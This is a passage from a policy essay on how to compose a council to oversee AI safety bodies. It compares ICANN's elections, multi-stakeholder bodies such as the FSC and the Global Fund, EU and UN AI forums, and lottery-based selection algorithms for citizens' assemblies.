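The worst complaints were about organised blocs. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study's *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001) traces how the largest formed. In May 2000 Japan had 338 verified members. Its government and internet industry feared losing the only Japanese seat on the board. They backed a campaign group whose member companies emailed employees, first urging them to register and later telling them how to vote. By 19 July Japan had 20,261 members and China had 71. A week later China had 28,732, after a counter-campaign that included a prize draw for a free computer. The ICANN At-Large Study Committee's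 *Final Report on ICANN At-Large Membership* (2001) quotes a Japanese critic's account of an internal Hitachi document that set the company a quota of 1,500 registrations.

Katoh, a Fujitsu employee backed by the Japanese government and several large companies, won 78 percent of the region's votes. The surge in registrations had also raised the number of endorsements other candidates needed, and a Taiwanese professor fell three endorsements short of getting on the ballot. The Japanese campaigners said they had checked the rules beforehand and found nothing that prohibited what they did.

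Germany also had a bloc, with 20,475 verified members against Britain's 2,150, and the spokesman of a hackers' club won there. Much of the energy came from press coverage and online communities, which is closer to ordinary campaigning. Rules for a future election would have to separate this kind of persuasion from an employer's instructions, which is difficult when people can vote online from an office computer.

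Regional seats did limit the damage. Katoh received 13,913 votes, 41 percent of all votes cast worldwide. That share would have made the Japanese bloc formidable in a single global contest, but under the regional rules it won one seat.

The experiment ended within 18 months. The foundation-funded NGO and Academic ICANN Study recommended keeping open elections and giving users half of the elected seats. ICANN's own study committee, under the former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt, wanted domain-name owners who paid a fee to elect six of the 19 directors. ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, opposed elections altogether. In his *President's Report* (2002), he called voting by a self-selected pool of unknown people "fatally flawed" and argued that governments, for all their faults, had a better claim to represent the public. He wanted governments to choose some of the board's members, who would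 come from outside government.

On 14 March 2002 ICANN's board declined to hold more global elections. ICANN's *ALSC Report and At Large* (2002) records the board's doubts about the cost and about an "easily captureable pool of self-selected and largely unverifiable voters". The board was hardly neutral, since Auerbach and Müller-Maguhn had both run as critics of ICANN. Auerbach later went to court to see the organisation's records. In his *Diary* (2002), he complains that the public saw none of the 14 March resolutions in advance and that directors received most of them only a few hours before the meeting.

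The board's doubts were still reasonable. Better servers and more time would have solved many of the technical problems, but ICANN had no dependable way to stop people from registering twice, and batch registrations apparently did occur in Asia. The Carter Center mentions the view that the real safeguard was how little people thought was at stake. An election to oversee the safety of frontier AI would lack that safeguard, and AI agents would now make false registrations much easier.

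A lottery alone would not have solved the problem, because the list of volunteers was already biased. If ICANN had drawn 100 people at random from its activated members, about 50 would have come from Asia and the Pacific, 31 from Europe and probably none from Africa. Organisers of a citizens' council would have to send invitations at random and set a share for each region before a draw could produce a council that resembles the world.

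### Which differences a council should mirror

No council can resemble the public in every respect. Six traits with three categories each produce 729 combinations, far more than a council has seats. *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), an earlier paper by Mansbridge, suggests how to choose which traits to represent. Left-handed people's perspective matters to a decision about the design of surgical instruments, but hardly at all to most other decisions. An oversight council should reflect the traits that change what someone would notice or want when judging an AI safety body.

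Organisers usually balance a council's membership by age, sex, education and place of residence. They can check most of these traits, and the public can easily see whether the council looks like them. But the traits are rough substitutes for experience. Two 40-year-old women with degrees may have very different lives, and one may work for an AI company.

Selection should take account of opinions about AI because people with strong views are more likely to volunteer. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, dealt with the same problem by matching its members to the public's level of concern about climate change. However, applicants can misstate their opinions to improve their chances. Members should also be free to change their minds, so the council can be expected to match public opinion only on its first day. It is probably enough to ask applicants one broad question about their hopes and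 fears for AI, before they know which answers are in short supply.

Exposure to harm is harder to define. A translator who has lost work to AI, or someone whose face has appeared in a fake video, may notice things that other members miss. But much of a safety body's work concerns catastrophes that would threaten everyone, though not equally. An engineered pandemic, for example, would do the most harm where hospitals are weakest. Reserving seats for the people most exposed also means deciding in advance which harms count, which is partly what the council is meant to discuss. It would be safer to guarantee such people a hearing as witnesses, and to reserve seats for them only when the council's task concerns a known harm to a known group.

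ICANN's election shows why occupation matters. The typical European voter was a man aged 20 to 39 who was a student or worked in software or the internet business. All five winners were men. Four worked for technology companies, and the fifth was a journalist and consultant (HPCwire, 2000). Reserving seats for each region did not prevent this, and people in nearly every region told the NGO and Academic ICANN Study that they wanted diversity beyond geography. An AI council could cap the number of members who work in technology. It should exclude anyone employed by the safety body or by a company whose models that body judges.

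Mansbridge argues that resemblance matters most to disadvantaged groups in four situations. It helps when members of the group mistrust outsiders, because they will speak more openly to one of their own. It also helps when the group's interests on an issue have not yet taken clear shape. When people have historically treated the group as unfit to govern, seeing its members in positions of power can change what others think of it. When the group sees an institution as having little legitimacy, seeing its own members in power there can change what it thinks of the institution.

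People's interests in AI are often unsettled. Few people have a fixed view on how much evidence a company should be allowed to redact, and few candidates campaign on it. When such a question comes up mid-term, there is no manifesto to consult, and a member who shares a group's life experience is more likely to react as the group would.

When members are chosen to resemble the public, colleagues may treat one member as the voice of a whole group. ICANN gave all of Africa a single director, whom 130 people took part in choosing. The only disabled member of a council may have to give "the disabled view" on every subject, even though disabled people don't all agree. Mansbridge acknowledges this problem and favours having several members from a group, partly so that they can disagree with one another. This is another reason to prefer a larger council, since a group that makes up 5 percent of the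 population can expect five seats out of 100 but less than one out of 12.

### Mixed designs

Each method has strengths the others lack, so a council could combine them. Ireland's Constitutional Convention, which began in 2012, had 66 citizens drawn by lottery, 33 politicians and an appointed chair. It recommended allowing same-sex marriage, which voters approved in a 2015 referendum. Politicians who have heard the same evidence as the citizens can defend the result in parliament. But they are also practised speakers, and on an oversight council some would belong to the party that runs the safety body.

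Members chosen by lottery and members chosen by election could sit in separate chambers. The lottery chamber would resemble the public, while voters would give the elected chamber its authority and could take it away. In Britain, a select committee of MPs could serve as the elected chamber. It would receive the lottery chamber's findings and have to reply to them in public. This would cost much less than a new national election.

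The drawbacks of having two chambers depend on what happens when they disagree. Suppose, for illustration, that each chamber would vote to censure a safety body in 80 percent of the cases that deserve it and 10 percent of those that don't, and that the two decide independently. If both must agree, they censure the body in 64 percent of deserving cases and 1 percent of undeserving ones. If either can act alone, the figures become 96 percent and 19 percent. A sensible rule would let either chamber demand documents or open an inquiry, where a mistake does little harm, but require both to agree before dismissing anyone or cutting a budget. Even then, a safety body could exploit the division by complying with whichever chamber was easier to satisfy.

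A panel of citizens chosen by lottery could also interview candidates for a small expert council and appoint its members. The council would then have skilled members without a minister picking them. Landemore and colleagues suggest a related approach for a global assembly on AI, whose governing body would include former members of citizens' assemblies, balanced between richer and poorer countries. Former members already know how experts and organisers can steer a discussion. But they are a small group, and if the same people kept returning, the process would lose much of the purpose of a lottery.

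The elected half of a human council would be the hardest to build. National parliaments could instead each appoint members to a second chamber, which would avoid ICANN's trouble with unverifiable voters and give the council some of the authority that Lynn thought only governments could provide. However, many parliaments are not freely elected, and the governments most determined to win the AI race could use their seats to protect that race.

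## Reserving seats for organised interests

A council can also represent people through organisations that already speak for them. A multi-stakeholder body divides its seats or votes among organised interests such as firms, governments and campaign groups. For an AI safety body, these might include AI developers, businesses that depend on their models, trade unions, researchers and civil rights groups.

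Somebody has to define the groups and decide which one each member belongs to. The rules must also set how each group fills its seats, how much weight each vote has and what counts as a majority. Changing any of these rules can reverse the result of a vote even if everyone's opinion stays the same.

### Chambers at the Forest Stewardship Council

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) sets standards for responsible forestry, and wood and paper from forests that meet them can carry its label. Its highest authority is a general assembly of its members, which include companies, campaign groups and individuals.

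FSC's *Statuts* (2026) divide the assembly into three chambers, each with a third of the vote. The economic chamber is for members with a mainly commercial interest, such as timber companies, retailers and the firms that certify forests. The social chamber includes trade unions and development groups, and the environmental chamber includes conservation groups. Each chamber has a North and a South sub-chamber, broadly for richer and poorer countries, and each holds half of the chamber's vote however few members it has. Individuals together can hold no more than 10 percent of a sub-chamber's vote, so organisations hold most of it.

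FSC's board decides which sub-chamber an applicant belongs to. Applicants also need letters of support from two existing members, at least one of whom should come from the chamber they want to join. This gives members some say over newcomers, each of whom reduces the voting weight of everyone else in the sub-chamber. The assembly elects the 12 board members, two for each sub-chamber. Certification firms, government-controlled bodies and trade associations can join the assembly but cannot sit on the board.

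The FSC (2025) rules for its latest assembly set three conditions for passing a motion. Members holding more than half of the voting power in each chamber must take part. The motion then needs a simple majority in every chamber and two-thirds of the weighted vote overall. Abstentions count only towards the first condition.

Suppose that every member is an organisation and that all of them vote yes or no on a motion to inspect certified forests less often.

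| Sub-chamber | Members | Yes votes | Share voting yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic, North | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| Economic, South | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Environmental, North | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| Environmental, South | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Social, North | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Social, South | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Total | 350 | 265 | 76% |

The motion fails even though more than three-quarters of the members vote yes. North and South count equally, so each chamber's result is the average of its two percentages, which is 85 percent in the economic chamber, 45 in the environmental and 60 in the social. The environmental chamber therefore rejects the motion, although 60 of its 100 members supported it. The overall result is the average of the three chambers, 63.3 percent, which is also too low.

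Each southern environmental group in the example has 7.5 times the weight of a northern company. If four more of these groups had voted yes, their chamber would have reached 55 percent and the overall vote exactly two-thirds, and the motion would have passed. Under the same rules, a motion that most members oppose could pass if nearly all the southern members were in favour.

The argument for weighting is that timber companies can't win by recruiting more timber companies, the way rival campaigns recruited voters for ICANN's election in 2000. The drawback is that any chamber can block change, including changes to the weights. At FSC's assembly in Panama in October 2025, members voted on 36 motions, and FSC lists 16 that passed. Two proposals to alter the balance of power are not on that list, though both appear in FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025). One would have adjusted the voting percentages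 of individuals and organisations, and the other would have created a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples.

The proposed Indigenous chamber had serious backing. FSC's *Amendments to Section 5.2 of the Rules of Procedure* (2025) proposed a special exception so that members could submit the motion during the assembly week, when the rules allowed no other new motions. Indigenous organisations currently join the economic, social or environmental chamber according to their main purpose, so Indigenous members are spread across all three. But a fourth chamber of equal size would cut each existing chamber's share from a third to a quarter, and all three would have to agree.

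An AI council would probably meet this problem sooner than FSC did. The interests in forestry are fairly old and settled, whereas people whose jobs or schools AI has begun to change may not organise for years. Groups that got seats at the start would have to give up some of their power to let newcomers in. An expiry date on the original division of seats would help, since the groups would have to agree on a new division instead of blocking any change.

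Taking part also requires money and time. According to FSC, membership fees differ between North and South, and organisations' fees also depend on their type and size. Members who cannot afford to travel can ask for help, which is given as funds allow, with priority for the South. Members can also vote online or give their vote to another member, even one from a different chamber. These measures make voting cheaper, but a small charity still needs someone to read 36 motions. Outsiders cannot easily tell which chamber usually gets its way, partly because only members can see the full details of motions.

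### Blocs at the Global Fund

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria pays for prevention and treatment, mostly with money from rich governments. Its board approves funding and can replace the executive director, which gives it much more direct power than most advisory councils have.

The bylaws of the Global Fund (2022) create 20 voting seats in two blocs of ten. The donor bloc has eight seats for donors, plus one each for private companies and private foundations. The other bloc represents the places where the money is spent. It has seven seats for developing countries and two for nongovernmental organisations (NGOs), one for richer and one for poorer countries. Its last seat is for someone from an NGO who has HIV or comes from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria. Each group chooses its representative by its own process, although the board can set minimum standards.

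The board tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, a motion needs two-thirds of the members present in each bloc, which means seven out of ten when everyone attends. Neither the donors nor the recipients can therefore set policy or commit the donors' money without the other bloc's agreement.

This arithmetic gives affected communities less power. The seven developing-country governments can win a vote in their bloc without the three NGO and community members, and the eight donors can win one in theirs without the company and the foundation, so no other member can block a motion that all the governments support. The three NGO and community members can block a motion only if at least one government in their bloc joins them, so their votes matter most when the governments disagree.

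Seats also represent very different numbers of people. Global Fund's *Constituencies* shows that France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States each have their own seat, while all of Eastern and Southern Africa shares one. Donor governments also have influence beyond their votes, because they can give less money after losing one.

The balance between the blocs has been hard to adjust. Like FSC's chambers, the blocs protect their members from newcomers as well as from one another. Garmaise reports in *Non-voting seat for new public donors created on Global Fund Board* that when new governments began to give money, the board converted an existing non-voting seat for them and left the voting rules unchanged. The board called this an interim measure, but the seat still had no vote in the bylaws as amended in May 2022.

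The board can also pass a motion without a vote unless four members of either bloc object. A motion to refuse funding, however, passes unless four members of *each* bloc object, so neither bloc can stop it alone. An oversight council could apply this second rule to motions to open an inquiry, which would make them hard to block.

### ICANN's power to remove its directors

ICANN gave up worldwide elections in 2002 and now answers to organised groups. In 2016 the US government stopped supervising it, and a new entity called the Empowered Community became its main overseer. Three of the Empowered Community's five members represent the organisations that run regional internet addresses, country domains such as .uk, and generic domains such as .com. The fourth represents governments, and the fifth, the At-Large Advisory Committee, represents ordinary internet users.

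The Community has strong formal powers. The Number Resource Organization (NRO), which represents the regional address registries, lists nine in its *ICANN Empowered Community*, including rejecting budgets, approving changes to fundamental bylaws, removing individual directors and recalling the whole board. The president is the only director the Community cannot remove. According to BTW Media's *The Empowered Community that is not a member*, its legal position is also secure because it formally appoints the other directors after ICANN's groups nominate them.

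According to guidelines from the GNSO, the generic-domain group, any individual can start a recall by petitioning one of the five groups. That group's representative then acts only on the group's instructions. This prevents representatives from making private deals, but every serious step requires several organisations to consult their members first.

The Community has used its powers sparingly. Around 2020, Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal* described its only real functions so far as approving board appointments and rubber-stamping the budget. The Community does not appear to have removed a director since. According to Murphy (2025), in *ICANN's mighty overlord flexes on transparency*, the first attempt by any of the five groups to organise a formal request for the board to reconsider a decision came in June 2025.

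That dispute was about the community review of ICANN's accountability and transparency, which its bylaws require every five years. The board had postponed the next one indefinitely and planned a broader review led by the chief executive. The users' committee objected, but a formal request needed the support of three of the five groups and no more than one objection. The committee had 21 days to win the support of two other groups.

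Murphy attributes the postponement partly to the overseers' exhaustion. Most ICANN participants are volunteers or have other jobs, and reviews and procedures had taken up so much of their time that the organisation struggled to get anything done.

The argument resumed in May 2026, when the board approved a bylaw change that would allow it to pause such reviews temporarily. The users' committee petitioned to reject the change. The address registries asked their regional communities whether to support the petition, received no message in favour and declined to back it, according to the NRO's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026). People may have stayed silent because they agreed with the board, or because they had not followed a dispute about the timing of reviews.

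The power to dismiss directors may be useful even if it is rarely used. Directors may behave better because they know the Community could dismiss them, and frequent dismissals would be a sign of bad management. But the threat works only if directors believe it, and ICANN's users' committee has had trouble gathering support even for much milder steps. An oversight council should probably let a single group use some powers alone, such as the right to demand documents, and require broad agreement only for dismissals.

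### AI bodies in late 2026

The closest AI equivalent is the Advisory Forum, which the European Union's AI Act created to advise the European Commission and the AI Board, a body of national governments. The Commission appointed 174 members in June 2026 from more than 700 applicants. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains that the law requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, on the commercial side, between small and large firms. Five public and standards bodies have permanent seats, including the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity.

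The Forum advises the Commission and the AI Board when either asks, and it publishes an annual report. The Commission must consult the Forum, among others, when it requests technical standards or drafts its own specifications. The Forum cannot block a decision of the European AI Office or remove anyone who works there. The Commission chooses the Forum's members and also runs the Office they advise.

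The members of the EU's advisory forum on the AI Act include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu*. Companies know things about their models that nobody else does, and excluding them from an advisory forum would waste that knowledge. But if the same companies sat on a council that judged the AI Office, they would be voting on their own regulator.

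Campaigners doubt that the Forum is balanced. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 members registered as non-profits, about a fifth of the total. ECNL, a non-profit law centre, has a seat itself and an interest in getting more seats for its allies. The count is also a rough guide, since universities can be non-commercial without being campaign groups. Campaigners also complain about timing, which is easier to check. The Commission took nine months to choose the members after applications closed, and meanwhile worked on guidelines about prohibited and high-risk AI without the Forum's advice. EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* says that changes to the Act were discussed with a small group drawn mostly from industry.

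The Forum became fully organised only on 16 November 2026. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, one from a digital rights organisation and one from a Portuguese AI company. The AI Office presented subjects it wanted advice on, and members chose between discussing AI companions and AI agents. It is too early to judge whether the advice will change anything.

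The UN General Assembly created two newer institutions in August 2025, one of which is a scientific panel. CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments and companies. The panel reserves no seats for organised interests, so it is an expert body rather than a multi-stakeholder one. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026.

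An earlier proposal, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), would have given those interests a place through separate advisory councils for industry and civil society. It also suggested an independent expert committee and a council of 40 states to approve the committee's main report. States could have changed the report's wording by a two-thirds vote, and any one state could have added a footnote of dissent. The industry and civil society councils could each have added a footnote only if all their members agreed, so a single member could have blocked it.

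The UN's other institution, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is open to governments and everyone else with a stake in AI. More than 3,000 people attended its first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the Dialogue's mandate, which is to discuss cooperation and share good practice. That mandate would not let it question an AI safety body and demand an answer.

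Fudan University (2026) describes the Dialogue as a place where states, companies, academics and social organisations speak on an equal footing. However, eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows that governments had a two-hour plenary on the first morning, while all the other groups shared one hour. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, hopes that the panel will supply evidence and the Dialogue will turn it into direction for policymakers. That would be useful, but policymakers would remain free to ignore that direction. The Dialogue's next meeting is due in New York in May 2027.

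Some legislators in the United States have proposed using private verifiers. A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, would have let the state's attorney general approve "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm its model caused. The bill had not become law by the end of 2025, though states may have passed relevant laws since.

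A verifier of this kind would be an AI safety body and would itself need oversight. If developers could choose among several verifiers, a strict one would risk losing customers to a lenient one. FSC faces a similar conflict with the firms that certify forests, which is a good reason to keep those firms off its board. A state could go further and assign verifiers to developers.

### How a council chosen by lottery compares

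Organisations can send people who already understand the subject. A union official may know how employers use AI to set shifts, and a security researcher can spot a badly designed test. Members chosen by lottery would need months to learn as much. But specialists tend to know only their own part of the subject, and their organisations expect them to defend set positions. A newcomer may be just as able to judge whether a safety body treated a complaint fairly.

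Organisations can also take part for longer than council members chosen by lottery, who leave when their terms end. A large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for ten years, and that person will remember what the safety body promised in the second year. But organisations differ greatly in the time and staff they can commit. ICANN's volunteers ran short of time despite representing established groups, and a small charity on the EU's Forum has to keep up with companies that have whole policy departments. A council chosen by lottery can pay all its members the same and give them a shared staff.

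Selecting members by lottery best protects their independence. A representative who angers the organisation that sent them may lose their job as well as their seat. Some campaign groups and researchers also depend on money from AI companies or their founders, so members in "civil society" seats are not necessarily independent of the industry. FSC requires members to abstain when their interests conflict with its own. If an oversight council applied a similar rule to anyone with a stake in the safety body's decisions, AI developers would have to abstain from most of the council's important votes.

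A lottery also reaches people whom no organisation represents. Someone who cleans offices at night, belongs to no union and has never thought much about AI has no route on to the EU's Forum, and neither does a pensioner who worries about AI but would never join a campaign. A safety body's mistakes could hurt these people, of whom there are many, as badly as anyone. Multi-stakeholder bodies do better with small groups that have a large stake, provided those groups are organised. The Global Fund, for example, guarantees a seat to affected communities, which a lottery might easily miss.

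### Giving the two different jobs

Organisations on the council are good at noticing problems, finding documents and persisting with complaints. But members chosen by lottery have a better claim to decide whether the safety body acted acceptably, because they have no organisation to protect.

A citizens' council might have 60 members chosen by lottery and a separate panel of 30 organisations, with ten from industry, ten from campaign groups and unions, and ten from research. Any four organisations from the same group could put a question to the safety body, which would have to answer in writing. If the four found the answer inadequate, they could ask for an inquiry, which would go ahead unless a majority of the citizens voted against it. This borrows the Global Fund's idea of putting the burden on those who want to stop a default outcome. Only the citizens would vote on the findings, but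 any organisation could publish a dissent.

Companies would dislike having seats but no veto. FSC can't easily act without timber companies' consent, because its scheme is voluntary and they can leave. Developers could likewise withdraw METR's access to their models if the council's findings offended them. Developers would have less leverage over a government institute with a legal right to enter and test, so the case for denying them a veto is strongest where the law requires them to cooperate.

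Campaign groups could abuse the arrangement too, by sending so many questions that the safety body had no time for its work. A yearly limit would make each group choose which questions to send. The organisations should meet separately from the citizens for most of the year, because professional advocates could otherwise dominate the discussion. When the organisations give evidence, the citizens should hear from companies and critics at the same session and be able to call either side back.

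## Drawing the members by lot

A citizens' council could use the same two draws as a citizens' assembly, one to decide who gets an invitation and one to pick members from the volunteers. In the second draw, a computer program keeps the number of members from each group within a quota. The main weakness is that people choose whether to volunteer, and those who accept an invitation tend to differ from those who ignore it.

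### Invitations and volunteers

A fair first draw needs a list of the whole population, which many countries lack. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2025) explains that organisers in the Nordic countries can use a central population register. In Britain and the United States, organisers write to households chosen at random from postal lists, which under-represent rural areas and non-English-speaking households, among others.

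In Germany each municipality keeps its own register of residents, and organisers have to apply to each one separately. The organisers of a national assembly on nutrition wanted to send 20,000 letters using the registers of no more than 80 municipalities, while giving every resident of the country an equal chance of an invitation. Many municipalities also won't let organisers contact more than about a tenth of their residents. Organisers had been relaxing some of these conditions, and Gölz and colleagues found a way to meet all of them.

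Typically only 2 to 5 percent of people invited agree to take part (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020, *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*). Climate Assembly UK sent out 30,000 invitation letters. A recent Swiss assembly on healthcare had a response of about 9 percent. It invited about 22,000 people (Mehr Demokratie, *Swiss citizens assembly wants sugar tax*), and 2,004 registered for its 100 places (University of Zurich, *A reflection of the Swiss population that is as diverse as possible*). More men than women registered, and the organisers corrected the imbalance in the second draw.

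At the usual response rates of 2 to 5 percent, a council would need to send 20,000 to 50,000 letters to get 1,000 volunteers. The postage is worth paying because a large pool makes every later step easier.

### Why volunteers get unequal chances

Suppose organisers send 10,000 invitations, half of them to graduates, and 200 graduates and 50 non-graduates volunteer. A simple lottery for 50 seats would give each volunteer a 20 percent chance and select, on average, 40 graduates and 10 non-graduates. If the organisers instead reserve 25 seats for each group, each graduate volunteer's chance falls to 12.5 percent and each non-graduate volunteer's rises to 50 percent.

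Invited graduates and non-graduates had the same 0.5 percent chance of a seat, since 5,000 people in each group received a letter and 25 got a seat. The quota looks unfair to the graduates in the pool because it cancels the advantage they got from volunteering four times as often.

Flanigan and colleagues turn this into a general rule. Let *q* be the probability that a particular person volunteers if invited. The organisers give each volunteer a weight of 1/*q*, and the volunteer's chance of a seat is the number of seats times that weight, divided by the total weight of the pool. In the example, *q* is 4 percent for graduates and 1 percent for non-graduates, so the weights are 25 and 100 and the pool's total weight is 10,000. With 50 seats, a graduate volunteer's chance is 50 × 25 / 10,000, or 12.5 percent, and a non-graduate's is 50 percent. An invited person's chance of joining the council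 is *q* times a volunteer's chance of a seat, so *q* cancels out and everyone invited has the same chance.

Nobody knows *q*, because organisers have records only of the people who said yes. Flanigan and colleagues estimated it by comparing the volunteers for one real assembly with a public survey of the general population. This method works only for traits recorded in both datasets.

Quotas make the same correction more roughly, and they treat everyone in a group alike. A retired non-graduate and a non-graduate with two jobs compete for the same 25 seats, though the retired one is probably much more likely to volunteer. Separate quotas for women and for young people also don't guarantee that the council will have its share of young women.

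### What quotas miss

Suppose half the population is worried about AI, and 4 percent of worried people volunteer when invited, compared with 2 percent of everyone else. From 10,000 invitations, the organisers get 200 worried volunteers and 100 others. A council drawn from this pool could match the population on age, sex, education and region and still have about two-thirds of its members worried about AI.

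Quotas on other traits may do little to correct this indirectly, even though worry about AI probably varies with education and politics. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested this approach with concern about climate change. They treated 1,151 survey respondents in the UK as a pool and repeatedly drew panels of 40. With no quotas, an average of 3.8 seats would have had to go to different people for a panel to match the pool's levels of concern. Quotas on seven demographic traits left the figure at 3.8, and adding a quota on political party reduced it only to 3.6. A direct quota on climate concern reduced it to 1.4.

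This test used the same pool as its benchmark, so the errors came from chance, not self-selection. A real pool's bias would add to them. Given this result, demographic quotas still seem unlikely to correct a pool in which two-thirds of the people are worried.

### The limits of size

Even a perfectly random draw can leave out small groups. A group that makes up 1 percent of the population would have almost 700,000 people in Britain, yet a random draw of 100 people has about a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of including none of them. A council would need 299 members to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. A quota can guarantee the group a seat, but only if the organisers thought of the group beforehand and somebody from it volunteered.

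Most assemblies have fewer than 100 members. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) gives a median of 40 for the cases in an OECD database. If 60 percent of the public supports a policy, support in a random group of 40 will usually fall between 45 and 75 percent. With 100 members, the margin is still almost 10 points either way, so a 55 to 45 vote on a council of 100 is weak evidence of which side the public would take.

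Spada and Peixoto add that assembly members, unlike survey respondents, influence one another. One persuasive member or one poor moderator can sway the whole group, and a different 100 people might have reached a different conclusion. They want organisers to stop claiming that assemblies represent the population. They think a better justification is that assemblies can include people whom other institutions leave out and can prevent organised minorities from dominating.

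An oversight council could still be useful even if much of this criticism is right. To judge whether an AI safety body gave honest reasons for a decision, the council needs varied members whom nobody handpicked, and small errors in its composition matter little. They matter more when the council sets a limit on acceptable risk. For those decisions, the members could split into two halves, deliberate separately and compare conclusions, which would at least show whether the result depended on who was in each half.

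### Three methods for the final draw

A real draw has to satisfy 20 to 30 quotas, and it can be hard for a computer to find even one panel that meets them all. Older programs picked members one at a time and avoided choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. This usually produced a valid panel, but some volunteers had almost no chance of being on it. In one British case, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats. Their average chance of selection was 6.4 percent, but the unluckiest volunteer's chance was at most 0.03 percent (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021, *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*). The volunteers with the lowest chances tended to have several traits that were over-represented in the pool.

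Three newer methods can be compared on an invented council with two seats. The council must have one graduate and one non-graduate, and one member must be under 40 and the other older. The pool has eight young graduates, two older graduates, two young non-graduates and one older non-graduate. A valid pair is either a young graduate with the older non-graduate (eight possible pairs) or an older graduate with a young non-graduate (four possible pairs).

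| Chance of a seat | LEXIMIN | GOLDILOCKS | MAXENTROPY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each young graduate | 10% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| Each older graduate | 10% | 28.2% | 16.7% |
| Each young non-graduate | 10% | 28.2% | 16.7% |
| The older non-graduate | 80% | 43.5% | 66.7% |

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues designed LEXIMIN to make the lowest selection chance among volunteers as high as possible, then raise the second-lowest as far as it can, and so on. It starts with a few valid panels and works out which lottery among them is best for the volunteers least likely to be chosen. Then it searches for another valid panel that would improve the result, adds it and recalculates. When no further panel would help, it draws one panel from the finished lottery. In the example, nobody has less than a 10 percent chance, but the older non-graduate is almost certain to get a seat.

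Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, designed GOLDILOCKS to avoid very high chances as well as very low ones. It uses the same kind of search but minimises a different score:

highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance

The average chance in the example is 15.4 percent, or two seats among 13 people. The LEXIMIN lottery scores about 6.7 and the GOLDILOCKS lottery about 5.7. GOLDILOCKS improves the score by nearly halving the older non-graduate's chance, but it also lowers the young graduates' chances.

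MAXENTROPY, from de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, gives every valid panel the same chance. The example has 12 valid pairs, so each has a chance of one in 12, and the older non-graduate belongs to eight of them. In principle, organisers could do this by drawing names from a hat, checking the quotas and starting again until a draw happened to meet them all. That could take practically for ever with a real pool, so the program takes a shortcut:

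1. It goes through the volunteers in order and counts how many valid panels could still be completed with each person and without them.
2. It includes each person with a probability equal to the share of those panels that contain them.
3. If there are too many quotas to count at once, it leaves some out of the count, checks them at the end and discards any panel that fails.

De Azevedo and Gölz tried this on 86 real selection problems with a limit of 20 minutes, and it produced a panel in 78. The eight problems where it failed all had quotas on at least eight traits, and most involved large panels. A council that holds a draw every year or two could let the program run for much longer, though it would still sometimes run short of memory.

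### How the methods compare

LEXIMIN is designed to give the volunteers least likely to be selected the highest possible chance of a seat. De Azevedo and Gölz found that, across 47 real cases that every method could handle, the lowest chance of any volunteer averaged 8.0 percent under LEXIMIN, 7.7 percent under GOLDILOCKS and 3.4 percent under MAXENTROPY. The highest chance averaged more than 90 percent under all three. In most of these cases, at least one volunteer was certain, or nearly certain, of a seat.

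That finding suggests that the quotas and the pool often matter more than the choice of program. Baharav and Flanigan tested nine real cases, and in four of them the quotas alone forced the program to choose a particular person. No program can avoid this, so the organisers would have to loosen a quota or find more volunteers.

The ranking is reversed for diversity. MAXENTROPY's panels contained about 11 percent more distinct combinations of traits than LEXIMIN's. De Azevedo and Gölz also removed one quota at a time to see how often a panel would meet it by luck. LEXIMIN and GOLDILOCKS sometimes had no chance of meeting the missing quota, because their lotteries contain only a small selection of the possible panels. Flanigan and Volić (2026) also point out in *The New Mathematics of Democracy* that a lottery with few panels can keep putting the same people together. An AI council's quotas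 will leave out some trait that later turns out to matter, so MAXENTROPY has an advantage here.

A lottery is more transparent if volunteers can check their own chances of selection. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers converted LEXIMIN's lottery into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and used lottery machines to draw the three digits live. Each volunteer could see how many of the panels included them. Baharav and Flanigan found that GOLDILOCKS could use such a list with hardly any change in volunteers' chances.

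MAXENTROPY is the easiest of the three to explain but works less well with a published list. A list of 10,000 panels for a pool of 1,000 people could misstate somebody's chance of selection by up to 2.5 percentage points, which is a lot if the true figure is 1 percent. A live draw also proves only that the final step was random. To show that nobody tampered with the list, organisers would have to publish the program and take the random number that starts it from a public event, such as a national lottery result.

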